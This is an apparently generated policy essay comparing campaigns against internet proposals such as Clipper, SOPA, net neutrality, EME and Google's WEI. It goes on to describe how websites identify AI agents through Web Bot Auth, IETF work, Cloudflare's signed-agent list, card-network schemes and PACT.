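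Google's certificate confirms where the key is stored, and a service can accept it from an operating system that Google has not licensed. In principle, an age app could therefore prevent copying and still run on GrapheneOS. Adding Play Integrity would rule that out. Germany's planned identity wallet, a related app for official documents, already lists Google Play services as a requirement. In *Question regarding Android App Attestation*, someone asked its developers why the key report was not enough.

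The Commission also controls the list of approved apps, and issuers are expected to give proofs only to apps on that list. Someone who compiles the published code themselves would have a working app, but no issuer would give it proofs. Linux users can scan a QR code with a supported phone, as with Google's test, but there is no Linux version.

The dispute remains open because the app is unfinished. Its project page, *Age Verification (AV) Android application*, describes it as under active development and leaves several security tasks to the countries that adopt it. On the related identity wallets, Sagstetter (2026), a head of unit at the Commission, wrote in a letter of 12 August that each member state is responsible for its own wallet's security design, and invited critics to propose alternatives in public. This gives critics more of a hearing than Google did. But if the strictest checks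 are left to national governments, critics may have to make the same case in up to 27 countries.

### Site-blocking bills return to Congress

American lawmakers largely avoided site blocking for more than a decade after SOPA. In January 2025 Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had been one of SOPA's leading opponents in the House, introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act (FADPA). She said she had worked on it for more than a year with the technology and film industries.

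| | SOPA and PIPA (2011) | FADPA (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have a site blocked | The Attorney General, through a court | Copyright owners, through a court |
| Who would have to block it | Internet providers and others that look up domain names | Internet providers with at least 100,000 subscribers, and domain name services with more than $100 million in annual revenue |
| Search engines, payment firms and advertising services | Had duties under a court order | No duties |
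| Method | PIPA specified domain names; SOPA required reasonable steps to prevent access | Left to the provider |

These changes address many of the objections from 2012. A judge has to approve the blocking of each site, the site's operator can contest the finding, and FADPA drops SOPA's letters to payment and advertising firms. But the bill would go further than SOPA by letting private companies obtain blocking orders, which the earlier bills reserved for the government.

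Four senators from both parties, led by Thom Tillis, introduced a similar bill, Block BEARD, in July 2025. Representative Darrell Issa, who had offered the OPEN Act as an alternative to SOPA, began drafting his own site-blocking bill.

Supporters of site blocking now have evidence they lacked in 2012. Dozens of countries order internet providers to block pirate sites, and the internet still works there. Opponents can point to blocks that cut off legitimate sites. In October 2024, Italy's anti-piracy system blocked Google Drive for several hours. In 2025, court-approved blocks on pirated football streams in Spain made unrelated websites unreachable because they shared internet addresses with the pirate sites.

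Only part of the old coalition re-formed. EFF and Public Knowledge opposed the new bills, but by the end of 2025 no site of Wikipedia's size had gone dark in protest. Two of the legislators who had led the resistance to SOPA were now writing bills themselves. Search and advertising companies had less reason to object because FADPA did not cover search or advertising. Neither bill had received a committee vote by the end of 2025, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Tillis will not be there to do this for his because he decided not to seek another term.

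### Britain's order to Apple

Apple offers an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection, which encrypts online backups, photos and notes so that only the user's devices hold the keys. Without it, Apple keeps keys to most of that material and can give the contents to police who have a warrant. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data the setting protects, as the *Washington Post* revealed a month later. The order reportedly covered users worldwide.

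Clipper's sponsors needed willing buyers and had to take public comments. By contrast, Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue a binding order directly to a company and forbids the company to reveal it. The public would not have known about the order without a leak.

Apple withdrew the setting from Britain in February 2025 instead of building a way into it, and challenged the order before a tribunal. This protected users elsewhere, but new British customers could no longer prevent Apple from holding keys to their backups. The government therefore obtained much of what key escrow was supposed to provide, without winning its case.

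The opposition resembled the alliance of the 1990s. More than a hundred companies, security experts and advocacy groups signed a letter against the order. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty took the British government to the same tribunal, and WhatsApp asked to support Apple's case. This time the US government was on their side. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, objected to British access to Americans' data and announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand.

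Britain issued a second order within weeks, limited to British users, the *Financial Times* reported that October. The narrower order met Washington's objection, which had been about Americans, and so separated the campaigners from their most powerful ally. It did not meet the engineers' objection, because criminals and foreign spies could look for the same way into British accounts. Apple had not restored the setting in Britain by the end of 2025.

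### Proposals that stayed dead

People are more likely to notice when a blocked proposal returns than when it doesn't, so cases like these cannot show how often proposals return. Some designs have not come back. NIST withdrew the Clipper standard in 2015, and no later administration has tried to sell the public a phone with escrowed keys, even though police still want access to encrypted data.

Large mailbox providers have not brought back Goodmail's per-message charge, but a blue symbol like Goodmail's has returned. In 2023, Gmail began showing a blue tick beside companies that had paid for a certificate proving they own their logo. The fee goes to the firm that issues the certificate, and the mail still passes through the spam filter. EFF's main fear in 2006 was that providers would let their filters get worse, and this fee gives Gmail no reason to do so.

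In August 2021 Apple announced software that would check photos on iPhones against a list of known child-abuse images before uploading them. Security experts and more than 90 civil-society groups objected that governments would demand additions to the list. Apple paused the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022, on the day it announced Advanced Data Protection. In 2023 a children's campaign group pressed Apple to bring scanning back. Apple refused, giving much the same reason the civil-society groups had given in 2021.

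## What separated the successes from the failures

Of the seven campaigns in the table below, three blocked the proposal, two reshaped it and two changed nothing. Net neutrality appears twice because mostly the same advocates asked the same agency for the same rules in 2014 and 2017, with opposite results.

| Case | Who decided | Whose cooperation the sponsor needed | Was industry split? | What happened if nobody acted | Outcome | How long it lasted |
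|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 1993–1996 | White House and NIST | Phone makers and buyers | Hardly: most firms opposed it | People bought other phones | Blocked | The chip never returned, but key escrow continued in other forms until about 1997 |
| CertifiedEmail, 2006 | AOL and Yahoo | Companies willing to pay per message | Yes: bulk mailers and a rival certifier objected | AOL launched it | Reshaped | Until Goodmail closed in 2011 |
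| SOPA and PIPA, 2011–2012 | Congress | A House majority, 60 senators and the president | Yes: film and music against internet firms | The bills expired | Blocked | 13 years, until new site-blocking bills |
| Net neutrality, 2014–2015 | FCC | Two more commissioners, then judges | Yes: operators against websites | No ban on blocking or paid priority | Reshaped | Three years, then reversed |
| Net neutrality, 2017 | FCC | Two more commissioners, then judges | Yes: operators against websites | The 2015 rules stayed | Repeal adopted | Still stands, after a court struck down the 2024 rules |
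| Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), 2012–2017 | W3C | Browser makers, who had already built it | Little | Browsers kept the feature | Standard adopted | Since 2017 |
| Web Environment Integrity (WEI), 2023 | Google | Chromium's API owners, then websites | Yes: rival browser makers objected | It stayed a prototype | Blocked | About two and a half years, until Google's phone test |

People usually attribute results like these to one of six causes. The next table marks which were present. A large protest means well over 100,000 people. The default favoured a campaign if it would have got its way had nobody acted. An implementer ready to refuse is a company that would have had to build the proposal into its product and was willing not to.

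| Case | Large protest | Business allies | Flaw shown by experts | Harm told in a sentence | Default favoured the campaign | Implementer ready to refuse | Campaign succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CertifiedEmail | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| SOPA and PIPA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Net neutrality, 2014–2015 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
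| Net neutrality, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EME | No | Few | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| WEI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. EME's critics, for example, showed a legal danger to security researchers rather than a fault in the code. But even if a few entries were reversed, no single cause would explain all seven results.

### The advantage of leaving things alone

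The best evidence on defaults comes from outside internet policy. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues argued that research on lobbying had relied too heavily on "captivating examples", so they drew a random sample. They selected organisations from legally required lobbying reports, with the busiest most likely to be chosen, and asked one lobbyist at each which issue he or she had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade relations with China to Medicaid payments for social workers' services in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed every issue for four years.

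Policy stayed the same on almost seven issues in ten during the first two years, and on six in ten after four years. Groups defending existing policy therefore started with better odds than groups trying to change it. Clipper, SOPA and WEI fit this pattern, since their opponents only needed things to stay as they were. EME fits too, but there the status quo favored its supporters, because browsers would have kept the feature whatever W3C did.

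Both net neutrality campaigns contradict the idea that the side favoured by inaction wins. In 2014 campaigners won a ban on blocking, although inaction would have left the country without one. They lost their rules in 2017, when inaction would have preserved them. Baumgartner and colleagues' figures on the presidency suggest why. In their statistical model, existing policy had an 88 per cent chance of surviving two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 per cent chance if it was. When the administration defended existing policy, challengers' chance of changing anything fell from 24 per cent to 6. Obama had called for strong rules in 2014, and Trump had promoted the commissioner who repealed them.

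The comparison is loose, because the sample leans towards issues that involved Congress and probably undercounts those that agencies settle alone. The interviews are also more than twenty years old, and in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the same 98 issues to see whether the findings still hold. Clipper is the clearest case against treating presidents as the deciding factor. The White House badly wanted the chip adopted, but its plan depended on people buying telephones that contained it, which a president could not make them do.

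### Business allies and money

Corporate support matches the outcomes more closely than any other factor in the table. Every campaign that obtained something had companies on its side, and the campaign against EME, which had few, obtained nothing. The exception is again 2017, when Google, Facebook and Amazon joined the protest and the FCC repealed the net neutrality rules anyway.

Scholars disagree about how much companies contributed even to successful campaigns. Cartwright (2018), in *Who cares about Reddit?*, argues that internet companies, not activists, were crucial to the defeat of SOPA and PIPA. Mitchell (2012) made a milder version of this argument in a Fortune column, *The secret behind the SOPA defeat*, two weeks after the blackout. The column quoted Lee Drutman of the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government group, who called the "David and Goliath" story mostly a myth. Google had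 spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first three quarters of 2011, against $1.3 million for Hollywood's trade association, and the internet industry had 246 lobbyists to the big media firms' 241. Mitchell still thought that public anger was the immediate cause of the defeat.

Yet according to a Slate article written before the House committee's December session, Hollywood was outspending Silicon Valley ten to one. The figures conflict partly because Drutman compared one company with one trade association, leaving out the record labels and the US Chamber of Commerce.

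Baumgartner and colleagues added up the money, staff, members and lobbyists of every organisation on each side of an issue. By that measure, one side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues. When that side wanted change, it got some change on five of 12 issues. When it was defending existing policy, it kept it on six of seven. Greater resources helped, but rich organisations usually faced other rich organisations, as happened over SOPA.

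Their sample, unlike the seven internet cases, also includes citizen groups that won without companies on their side. Business faced coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations on sixteen issues. Business won nine of these and the coalitions won seven. Unions won only two of the eleven issues on which labour and business took opposite sides. So corporate support may not be necessary for success, even though every successful campaign in the table had it.

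Benkler and colleagues, whose link study credits the public campaign against SOPA, cite a 2013 article by the political scientist Susan Sell. In its title she calls the episode the revenge of the "nerds" and describes collective action against "intellectual property maximalism", the push for ever stronger copyright and patent rights. If that description is right, it is partly a mistake to ask whether Google or Reddit defeated the bills, because each side of the coalition had something the other lacked.

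### Crowds and slogans

According to Geist (2012), seven million people signed Google's petition during the blackout of January 2012, 162 million saw Wikipedia's protest page, and eight million of those viewers looked up how to contact their representatives. That is about one viewer in twenty, which is a lot for a bill about copyright enforcement.

But the 2017 net neutrality campaign was also huge and it failed, while the much smaller protest against WEI succeeded. Baumgartner and colleagues found hardly any relationship between how much attention an issue received and whether policy changed. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation was 0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. They measured attention from the press and government rather than petition signatures, so their result does not rule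 out that a crowd can sway undecided legislators. Crowds may matter most when many legislators have not yet taken a position, as with PIPA.

A good slogan did not reliably separate successes from failures either. Yetgin, Young and Miranda (2012), in *Cultural Production of Protest Frames and Tactics*, thought the movement against SOPA should have been "doomed to failure", partly because the issue was too abstract. Campaigners got round this by talking about censorship instead of domain names, just as DearAOL had talked about an "email tax". But the net neutrality campaign had an equally simple message when it won in 2015 and when it lost in 2017. Google dropped WEI even though the proposal was hard to explain to anyone who did not know what attestation meant.

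Mitchell wrote that SOPA was easy to demonise because nothing in it appealed to the average person and because both parties had members on each side. Benkler and colleagues also wondered whether copyright cuts across party lines in a way that few issues do. Net neutrality, by contrast, divided the commissioners by party every time, so its fate depends on elections. Partisan division does not necessarily make change less likely, since Baumgartner and colleagues found policy change about as common on partisan issues as on others.

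### Experts and the people they have to persuade

SOPA's opponents collected unusually strong technical support. The Center for Democracy and Technology's list, *Growing Chorus of Opposition to “Stop Online Piracy Act”*, included letters from 83 internet inventors and engineers, from nine large internet companies, and from Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre. Sandia's reviewers made much the same objections to blocking domain names as the five engineers who had studied PIPA. The sponsors of both bills had begun to give up domain name blocking before the blackout.

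Experts also exposed weaknesses in Clipper and WEI, but expert warnings were not enough with EME. W3C heard for years about the danger to security researchers and still published the standard without protecting them. The cases differ in whom the flaws harmed. The flaws in Clipper, SOPA and WEI damaged things their sponsors wanted, respectively working wiretaps, secure domain names and a reliable test for bots. EME's flaw put people outside the negotiation at risk, while the films still played and the studios were satisfied.

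Advocates have also tried to reach engineers earlier, while they are still writing a standard. For her doctoral thesis in internet governance, *Changing Minds and Machines*, Cath (2021) studied human rights advocates inside the IETF, where engineers are now working out how AI agents should identify themselves to websites. She drew on archives, 65 interviews and three years of fieldwork between 2017 and 2020.

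In October 2014 two advocates proposed to study how internet protocols affect human rights. They set up a group in the IETF's research arm. About 75 people eventually took part, roughly a third each from companies, advocacy groups and universities. After three years of meetings and mailing-list debate, the group published RFC 8280, which gives engineers questions to consider when they design a protocol. Cath's *The Technology We Choose to Create* recounts that the advocates then had limited success getting engineers to use it.

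She traces the resistance to a belief, shared by most participants, that protocols are voluntary and that designers therefore cannot and should not prescribe how people use them. Because a browser maker can refuse a standard, engineers had a reason to disclaim the standard's social effects. Advocates had particular trouble pressing concerns that nobody could measure, test statistically or observe on the network. In contrast, the objection to SOPA's domain name blocking was easy to accept, because anyone could check that a substituted answer would lack a valid signature.

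Cath co-wrote RFC 8280, so she had a stake in the effort. Even engineers who read the document with goodwill might have made little use of it if it did not help them choose between two designs. Her interviews are better evidence of how participants thought than of what would have happened in a friendlier organisation.

The IETF charges nothing to join a mailing list, but the human rights group needed years of sustained attendance to produce one advisory document. Taking part could also be unpleasant. In slides for a meeting of network operators, Cath (2021) quoted a woman who said there was a limit to what she would put up with to raise a valid question. Cath wrote on HackCurio, a site about hacker culture, that the IETF had a reputation for running on "loud men talking loudly". In a later chapter, *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally*, Cath (2026) concluded that this culture systematically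 disadvantages women and participants without commercial backing, although no rule excludes them.

The IETF's leaders describe the same organisation by its rules. Its chair, Roman Danyliw, listed individual participation, regardless of affiliation, among its principles at a session in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy* (2025). Both descriptions can be accurate. One person with a sound objection can stop a bad protocol, but that person has to be there, understand the draft and stay until the group answers.

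### Implementers who can refuse

A voluntary proposal can fail if the companies that would need to adopt it refuse. Phone makers other than AT&T did not build Clipper into commercial products, and WEI could not ship in Chrome without the approval of Chromium's API owners. Refusal took longer to hurt CertifiedEmail. AOL and Yahoo wanted it in 2006, so the coalition could only bargain, but when Yahoo later left, Goodmail lost business it could not replace.

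SOPA is an exception because its opponents succeeded even though internet providers would have had to obey the law. Legislators refused to pass it, which suggests that what matters is whether someone can refuse, whatever their job is. A campaign can realistically hope for a refusal only if the person refusing can bear the consequences. Mozilla disliked EME but accepted it for fear of losing users who watched Netflix, whereas it lost nothing by opposing WEI.

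This explanation risks becoming circular, because after any success one can find somebody who refused. It is useful only if a campaign can identify that person beforehand, which was often possible. For instance, Pai's views were public before the 2017 campaign began, and the browser makers' support for EME was public before W3C's members voted.

### Why the causes are hard to prove

Six causes that can each be present or absent make 64 possible combinations, and seven cases cover at most seven of them, so many rules will fit the evidence. For example, all seven cases fit the rule that a campaign succeeds if it has business allies and either experts have shown a flaw or the default works against the campaign. That rule is absurd, since nobody would expect an unfavourable default to help, but a more sensible rule that fits equally well has no better statistical support.

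The causes also occur together. SOPA had five of the six, so we can't tell from the blackout which of them mattered. Observers at the time had the same difficulty, and TechFreedom's *Who Really Stopped SOPA and Why* described a fight in which it was hard to tell "who was really directing the troops".

The sample also favors campaigns that became famous by succeeding. People remember the SOPA blackout because it worked, and a blackout that failed to stop a bill would have attracted fewer studies. Six of the seven campaigns tried to stop a change, and three succeeded. As a rough comparison, six in ten of the lobbying issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied saw no change in four years, usually without mass protest. At that rate, three or four of six proposed changes would have failed without a campaign. The comparison is unfair to the campaigns, because a proposal frightening enough to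 provoke a protest is probably closer to adoption than a typical lobbyist's request. PIPA, for example, already had a date for a Senate vote. Still, because many proposals fail without protest, a list of blocked proposals is poor evidence that protest blocks them.

Sponsors' explanations call for similar caution. Google's engineers credited feedback when they dropped WEI, but a company that had lost interest in a product or feared legal trouble would also have reason to thank its critics. AOL said in 2006 that it had been planning its offer to charities for weeks before the protest, but it had reason to deny that the protest had worked, because admitting defeat would have invited more demands. Messages people wrote before the outcome was settled are more reliable, such as Rick Byers's statement in July 2023 that he would not personally approve WEI as it stood.

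Two inferences are less affected by these problems than the rest, because each compares two similar cases. The larger of the two net neutrality campaigns failed after the majority on the commission changed, so a large campaign cannot be enough when the decision-makers have already made up their minds. Campaigners stopped the browser feature WEI while it was still a prototype but did not stop EME, which supports acting before products depend on a proposal. This second inference is weaker because the two features also differed in how many users wanted them.

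Campaign victories may last longer when more people must agree to reverse them. Three commissioners were enough to undo the net neutrality rules, and they did so within three years. Reviving a plan like SOPA requires a House majority, 60 senators and a president, and more than a decade passed before legislators seriously tried. The evidence does not support ranking the six causes or estimating a campaigner's odds of success.

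### What the campaigns stopped, and what they got wrong

Somebody loses when a proposal is blocked, and the campaigns' accounts rarely mention this. Foreign sellers of fake medicine remained hard to act against after SOPA failed, because the narrower OPEN Act failed too. Websites kept fingerprinting their visitors after WEI was dropped, though WEI was meant to reduce the practice. If EFF had kept EME out of browsers, studios would probably have steered viewers back to plug-ins or into apps.

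Some campaigners also misdescribed what they were fighting, as DearAOL did with its "email tax". *Kill the Internet—and Other Anti-SOPA Myths*, an article in the left-leaning magazine *The Nation*, criticized progressives for accepting the technology industry's talking points about SOPA without the scrutiny they gave politicians. It described the dispute as a fight between two giants and preferred Hollywood, on the grounds that no internet company had ever paid a writer or filmmaker an advance.

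The bills' supporters made misleading claims of their own. Techdirt's *The SOPA/PIPA Protests Were Not Pro-Piracy… They Were Anti-Crony Capitalism* (2012) quotes one who promised that SOPA covered only foreign sites and would not touch Facebook or YouTube. As first introduced, the bill would also have let copyright owners act against American sites. After the blackout, the RIAA, the record industry's trade association, defended PIPA as carefully devised and almost unanimously supported in the Senate. Techdirt's *RIAA Totally Out Of Touch* replied that Congress had held no hearings on PIPA and only one on SOPA, where five witnesses supported the bill and one, from Google, opposed it.

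## How AI agents are being identified and admitted

AI agents have made it harder for websites to tell who is visiting. An agent often runs on its operator's computer in a data centre, so the requests a website receives come from that machine and reveal little about the operator's customer.

Bryan Becker set out the websites' complaint on 5 November 2026 in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites and sells them tools for managing bots, so it was arguing for its own customers. Becker wrote mainly about agents that run on an operator's computers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, says that the site pays when a customer disputes an order, when someone abuses a password, and when an agent reads an article without anyone seeing the advertisements.

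For years, VPNs and similar services have hidden visitors from websites by passing their traffic through another company's computers. A site could refuse these visitors and ask them to switch the service off. Becker thinks this will stop working once most visitors come through agents, although he gives no date. He wants customers and websites to keep the same relationship, and the same security duties, whatever stands between them.

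Websites have several reasons to want to know about an agent, and each requires different information. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026), a consultant on digital identity, gives the example of an agent that books a trip over its user's budget. Working out who should pay would require knowing who was involved, what the user had authorised and what the agent did. A site that only wants to avoid being overloaded needs much less. Flanagan points out that knowing which software made a request does little to help a site decide whether to allow it. She adds that a site may be able to check an agent's authority without learning the name of the person who gave it.

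### How much traffic comes from agents

Nobody measures the whole web. The best recent figures come from security companies counting visits on their own networks. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, collected several of them and warned that they are not directly comparable:

| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Traffic that no person directly started | More than half in 2026, for the first time |
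| Cloudflare | Daily requests from AI agents | Up more than 1,700% in the year to September 2026 |
| DataDome | AI's share of all requests | 1.7% in June 2026, up 82% in a year |
| Ruishu Information, in China | Share of traffic driven by AI agents | From below 1% in early 2025 to 8–12% by mid-2026 |
| HUMAN Security | Where agents' visits landed in June 2026 | 79% on product and search pages, 2.3% on checkout and payment pages |

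The first figure covers all automated traffic, including search engines' crawlers and programs that collect text for training AI models, so it does not mean that agents make up half the traffic. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) calls agents the fastest-growing part of automated traffic. A rise of 1,700 per cent means eighteen times as many requests, which may still be few if the starting number was small. The announcement also introduced tools that let website owners see, exclude or charge agents, so Cloudflare had a commercial reason to stress the growth.

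The share Ruishu reports for agents is roughly five to seven times the share DataDome reports for AI. The two companies protect different websites and may define AI traffic differently, so the gap does not show that either is wrong. Both report growth, which is about all the figures can establish.

HUMAN's figures suggest that agents mostly browse and rarely buy. Out of 1,000 agent visits, 23 reached a payment page. KIberblick's *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* (2026) concludes that this is a good moment to write rules, before agents place a large share of orders. HUMAN also found that four products (Comet, Claude, Atlas and ChatGPT Agent) produced about 92 per cent of the agent traffic it saw. Comet and Atlas are browsers that people install on their own computers, so much of this traffic does not come from the remotely hosted agents that Becker wrote about.

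### How a signed request works

Websites have three common ways to recognise a bot, and Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google explain the weakness of each in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). A bot can state its name in the "User-Agent" line of its request, but any other program can state the same name. A site can check the internet address a request came from, but operators often rent computers from cloud companies, so the address may not show who runs the bot. The bot and the site can also share a secret password, but this is impractical for an agent that may visit any site on the web.

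Cloudflare proposed a fourth method, Web Bot Auth, in May 2025, in which the bot signs each request:

1. The operator creates a private key and a public key, and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software selects the parts of the request to sign. These must include the site's name or the page's full address, along with the time of signing and an expiry time.
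3. The software signs those parts with the private key. It sends the signature with the request, and adds the web address of the public key.
4. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches the public key from that address or uses a saved copy.
5. It checks the signature and the expiry time, then decides whether to allow, slow down or block the request.

In one example in the draft, a signature expires 11,111 seconds after signing, or just over three hours. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, because anyone who copies a signature may be able to reuse it until it expires. If an agent signs only the name of a shop when it looks at a pair of shoes, anyone who intercepts the request could attach the same signature to a different request to that shop, such as an order. The agent can prevent this by also signing the page's address and the type of request.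 It can also add a number that it uses only once, so that the site can reject a repeat. The draft recommends these protections but does not require them.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature ties the request to a key published at a particular web address. Like any digital signature, it does not show who the signer is or whether they are honest. Meunier and Major add that it does not show whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key there and send valid signatures.

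The signature is more useful for recognising an agent that has visited before. A website that has had no trouble from an operator's agents can keep letting them in, even after the operator replaces its keys, because the operator's web address stays the same. An operator with a bad record can start again under a new address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since they designed the system for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

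Web Bot Auth also doesn't identify the customer an agent is acting for. The June version of the draft told operators not to tie a key to an individual person, so that sites could not use signatures to track people. Meunier and Major leave others to work out how an agent should show that a customer gave it permission. If an agent buys the wrong plane ticket, its signature can lead the airline to the operator's web address but cannot show what the customer asked for. Web Bot Auth therefore deals with only part of the problem Becker described.

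Signing is voluntary, and each website decides how to treat visitors that don't sign. Under the June version, a site could refuse an unsigned request and ask the program to try again with a signature.

### The IETF working group

The IETF approved a working group on Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025, according to the group's history page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. Its charter covers search engines, web archives, link checkers, crawlers that gather AI training data, and agents that visit sites for people. The charter excludes identifying an agent's user, rating bots' reputations, and detecting bots that don't take part. Another IETF group is working on a way for publishers to state whether AI companies may use their material. That group does not enforce those preferences or identify crawlers, as Flanagan explains in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026).

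Under the charter, the group must produce a standard for signing requests, a standard way for a bot to supply more information about itself, and guidance on running the system. The guidance must also "address impacts on the openness of the web". The group should also consider the extra work that authentication creates for bots and websites, and avoid "architectural bottlenecks". The charter doesn't define harm to openness, so the participants have to decide among themselves what counts.

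The group met in Montréal twelve days after the IETF approved its charter, and several engineers asked it to define the problem before discussing solutions. The chairs dropped the planned presentations of detailed proposals. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, co-chair David Schinazi said at the end of the session that the chairs had perhaps "jumped the gun" and that many in the room disagreed with the charter.

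The group has since missed its first deadlines, which were to send both standards to the IETF's steering group for approval by April 2026. In July the IETF's website still listed the signature proposal as an individual draft, meaning that the working group had not adopted it. Meunier and Major's August revision was also an individual draft, although they now intended it to become a standard. The guidance on openness was due in August, but the closest item on the group's July agenda was a 15-minute talk on best practice for crawlers, to be held "as time permits".

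That agenda, which the IETF (2026) published before the meeting, gave 40 minutes each to the signature draft and to a rival. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, want a website to be able to check that a bot has met certain conditions without learning which bot it is:

1. A bot registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether it meets a published policy. The policy might require a registered company behind the bot, or a payment of $100.
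2. The anchor gives the bot a signed endorsement.
3. On its first visit to a site, the bot sends a mathematical proof that it holds an endorsement from that anchor. The proof does not reveal which bot it is.
4. The site gives the bot a credential that is good for a limited number of requests.
5. The bot uses the credential on later visits, and the site cannot link those visits to each other.

The proof includes a code that stays the same for one site during a set period. If a bot reuses its endorsement to get a second allowance, the site detects the repeated code and refuses. A site could limit each bot from an anchor to 1,000 pages a day without knowing which bot is which.

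Because bots are anonymous, a site cannot admit or ban a particular one. Rescorla and Barnes chose this deliberately, to make it hard for sites to discriminate against individual bots. Anonymity also makes some kinds of abuse harder to trace, and a bot could register several times if the anchor's checks were cheap and easy to pass. They warn that nobody has yet analysed the security of their design in depth.

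By November 2026 other IETF groups were discussing agents too. At the San Francisco meeting, Flanagan heard engineers from two groups discuss whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. An agent can start other agents to do parts of a job, so a site may not know which of them it needs to identify.

### Cloudflare's list and the registries

Companies have not waited for the IETF. In August 2025 Cloudflare began classifying some bots as "signed agents", as Lee describes in *The age of agents*. To qualify, an agent must take its directions mainly from an end user rather than from the company that runs it. The agent, or the remote browser it uses, must sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, and the operator must follow Cloudflare's policy. The first four signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, and Cloudflare also included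 its own remote browser.

Operators apply through a form, and Cloudflare decides which agents to list. Agent Community, a site that has criticised the programme, reports that an agent must also reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes it if its traffic dies down. If so, a small developer could meet every other requirement and still be left off. The list is public. Cloudflare's website customers choose how to treat the listed agents, and the company said that its larger customers would be able to allow or block the whole group with one rule.

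Cloudflare has also designed a way for others to keep lists of agents. Its *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes a registry as a plain text file containing the web addresses of agents' public keys. A university could publish one for research bots anywhere, and a website could import several registries. Each agent can also publish a card with its name, a contact address, its purpose and how many requests it expects to make. The operator fills in the card itself, so a website that relies on it is trusting the operator to be accurate.

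Amazon had a practical reason to support this. Its AgentCore service runs browsers for other companies' agents and signed all their requests with a single key, so websites could recognise the service but not the individual companies using it. Amazon intends to give each customer its own key, so Cloudflare and others will need a way to collect many keys. In June 2026 two Cloudflare engineers and one from Amazon submitted the format to the IETF in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026).

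The format lets anyone publish a list, but websites don't have to use it. In the June version of their draft, Meunier and Major acknowledged that public lists of keys pose a problem because somebody has to control what goes on them. A website owner without time to compare lists will probably use the one that comes with the security service they already pay for.

### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

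Shops have more at stake than most websites, because they have to decide whether to accept an order. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in 2025, use Web Bot Auth and add information about payment. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how Cloudflare would check an agent for a shop:

1. The agent's developer registers with Visa or Mastercard, which adds the agent's public key to its own directory.
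2. The agent signs each request to the shop. It includes a label that says whether it is browsing or paying, and a number that it uses only once.
3. Cloudflare looks up the key in the card network's directory.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired, that nobody has already used the number, and that the label is valid.
5. It verifies the signature, and the shop decides whether to deal with the agent.

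The number and the label fill gaps in Web Bot Auth. The number prevents a copied request from being reused, and the label prevents a signature for viewing a catalogue from passing as permission to pay. The schemes also let a shop connect the agent to a consumer, because the card network knows who holds the card. If an order goes wrong, the shop has someone to contact and a company to appeal to, which a signature alone does not provide.

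A card network also decides which shopping agents count as trusted. Cloudflare planned a ready-made rule that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard skip a shop's other bot checks. The rule would be optional, but a shop that blocked most bots and wanted agents' business would have a good reason to use it. American Express planned to build its own scheme on Web Bot Auth too. Agents that pay by other methods could still visit if they passed the ordinary checks.

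### PACT: websites vouching for visitors

In June 2026, Cloudflare announced another system, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the online shopping company Shopify. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, a website where a visitor is well established would give the visitor's browser an anonymous token, which the browser could show to other sites as a sign that the visitor can be trusted. Someone with an old account at an online shop might get into a news site without solving a puzzle. The token would not reveal the visitor's identity to the news site, and nobody could use it to reconstruct the visitor's browsing history.

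The partners want PACT to cover both people and authorised agents, because many agents act for people with a legitimate reason to visit. PACT checks whether a known website trusts the visitor, whereas the card networks check whether the agent's developer has registered. Apple's tokens rely on evidence from a device that its manufacturer controls, which Mozilla disliked and PACT does not require. In the announcement, as reprinted by Pipeline, Mozilla's Bobby Holley said that automated traffic was pushing websites towards paywalls, identity checks and "invasive tracking".

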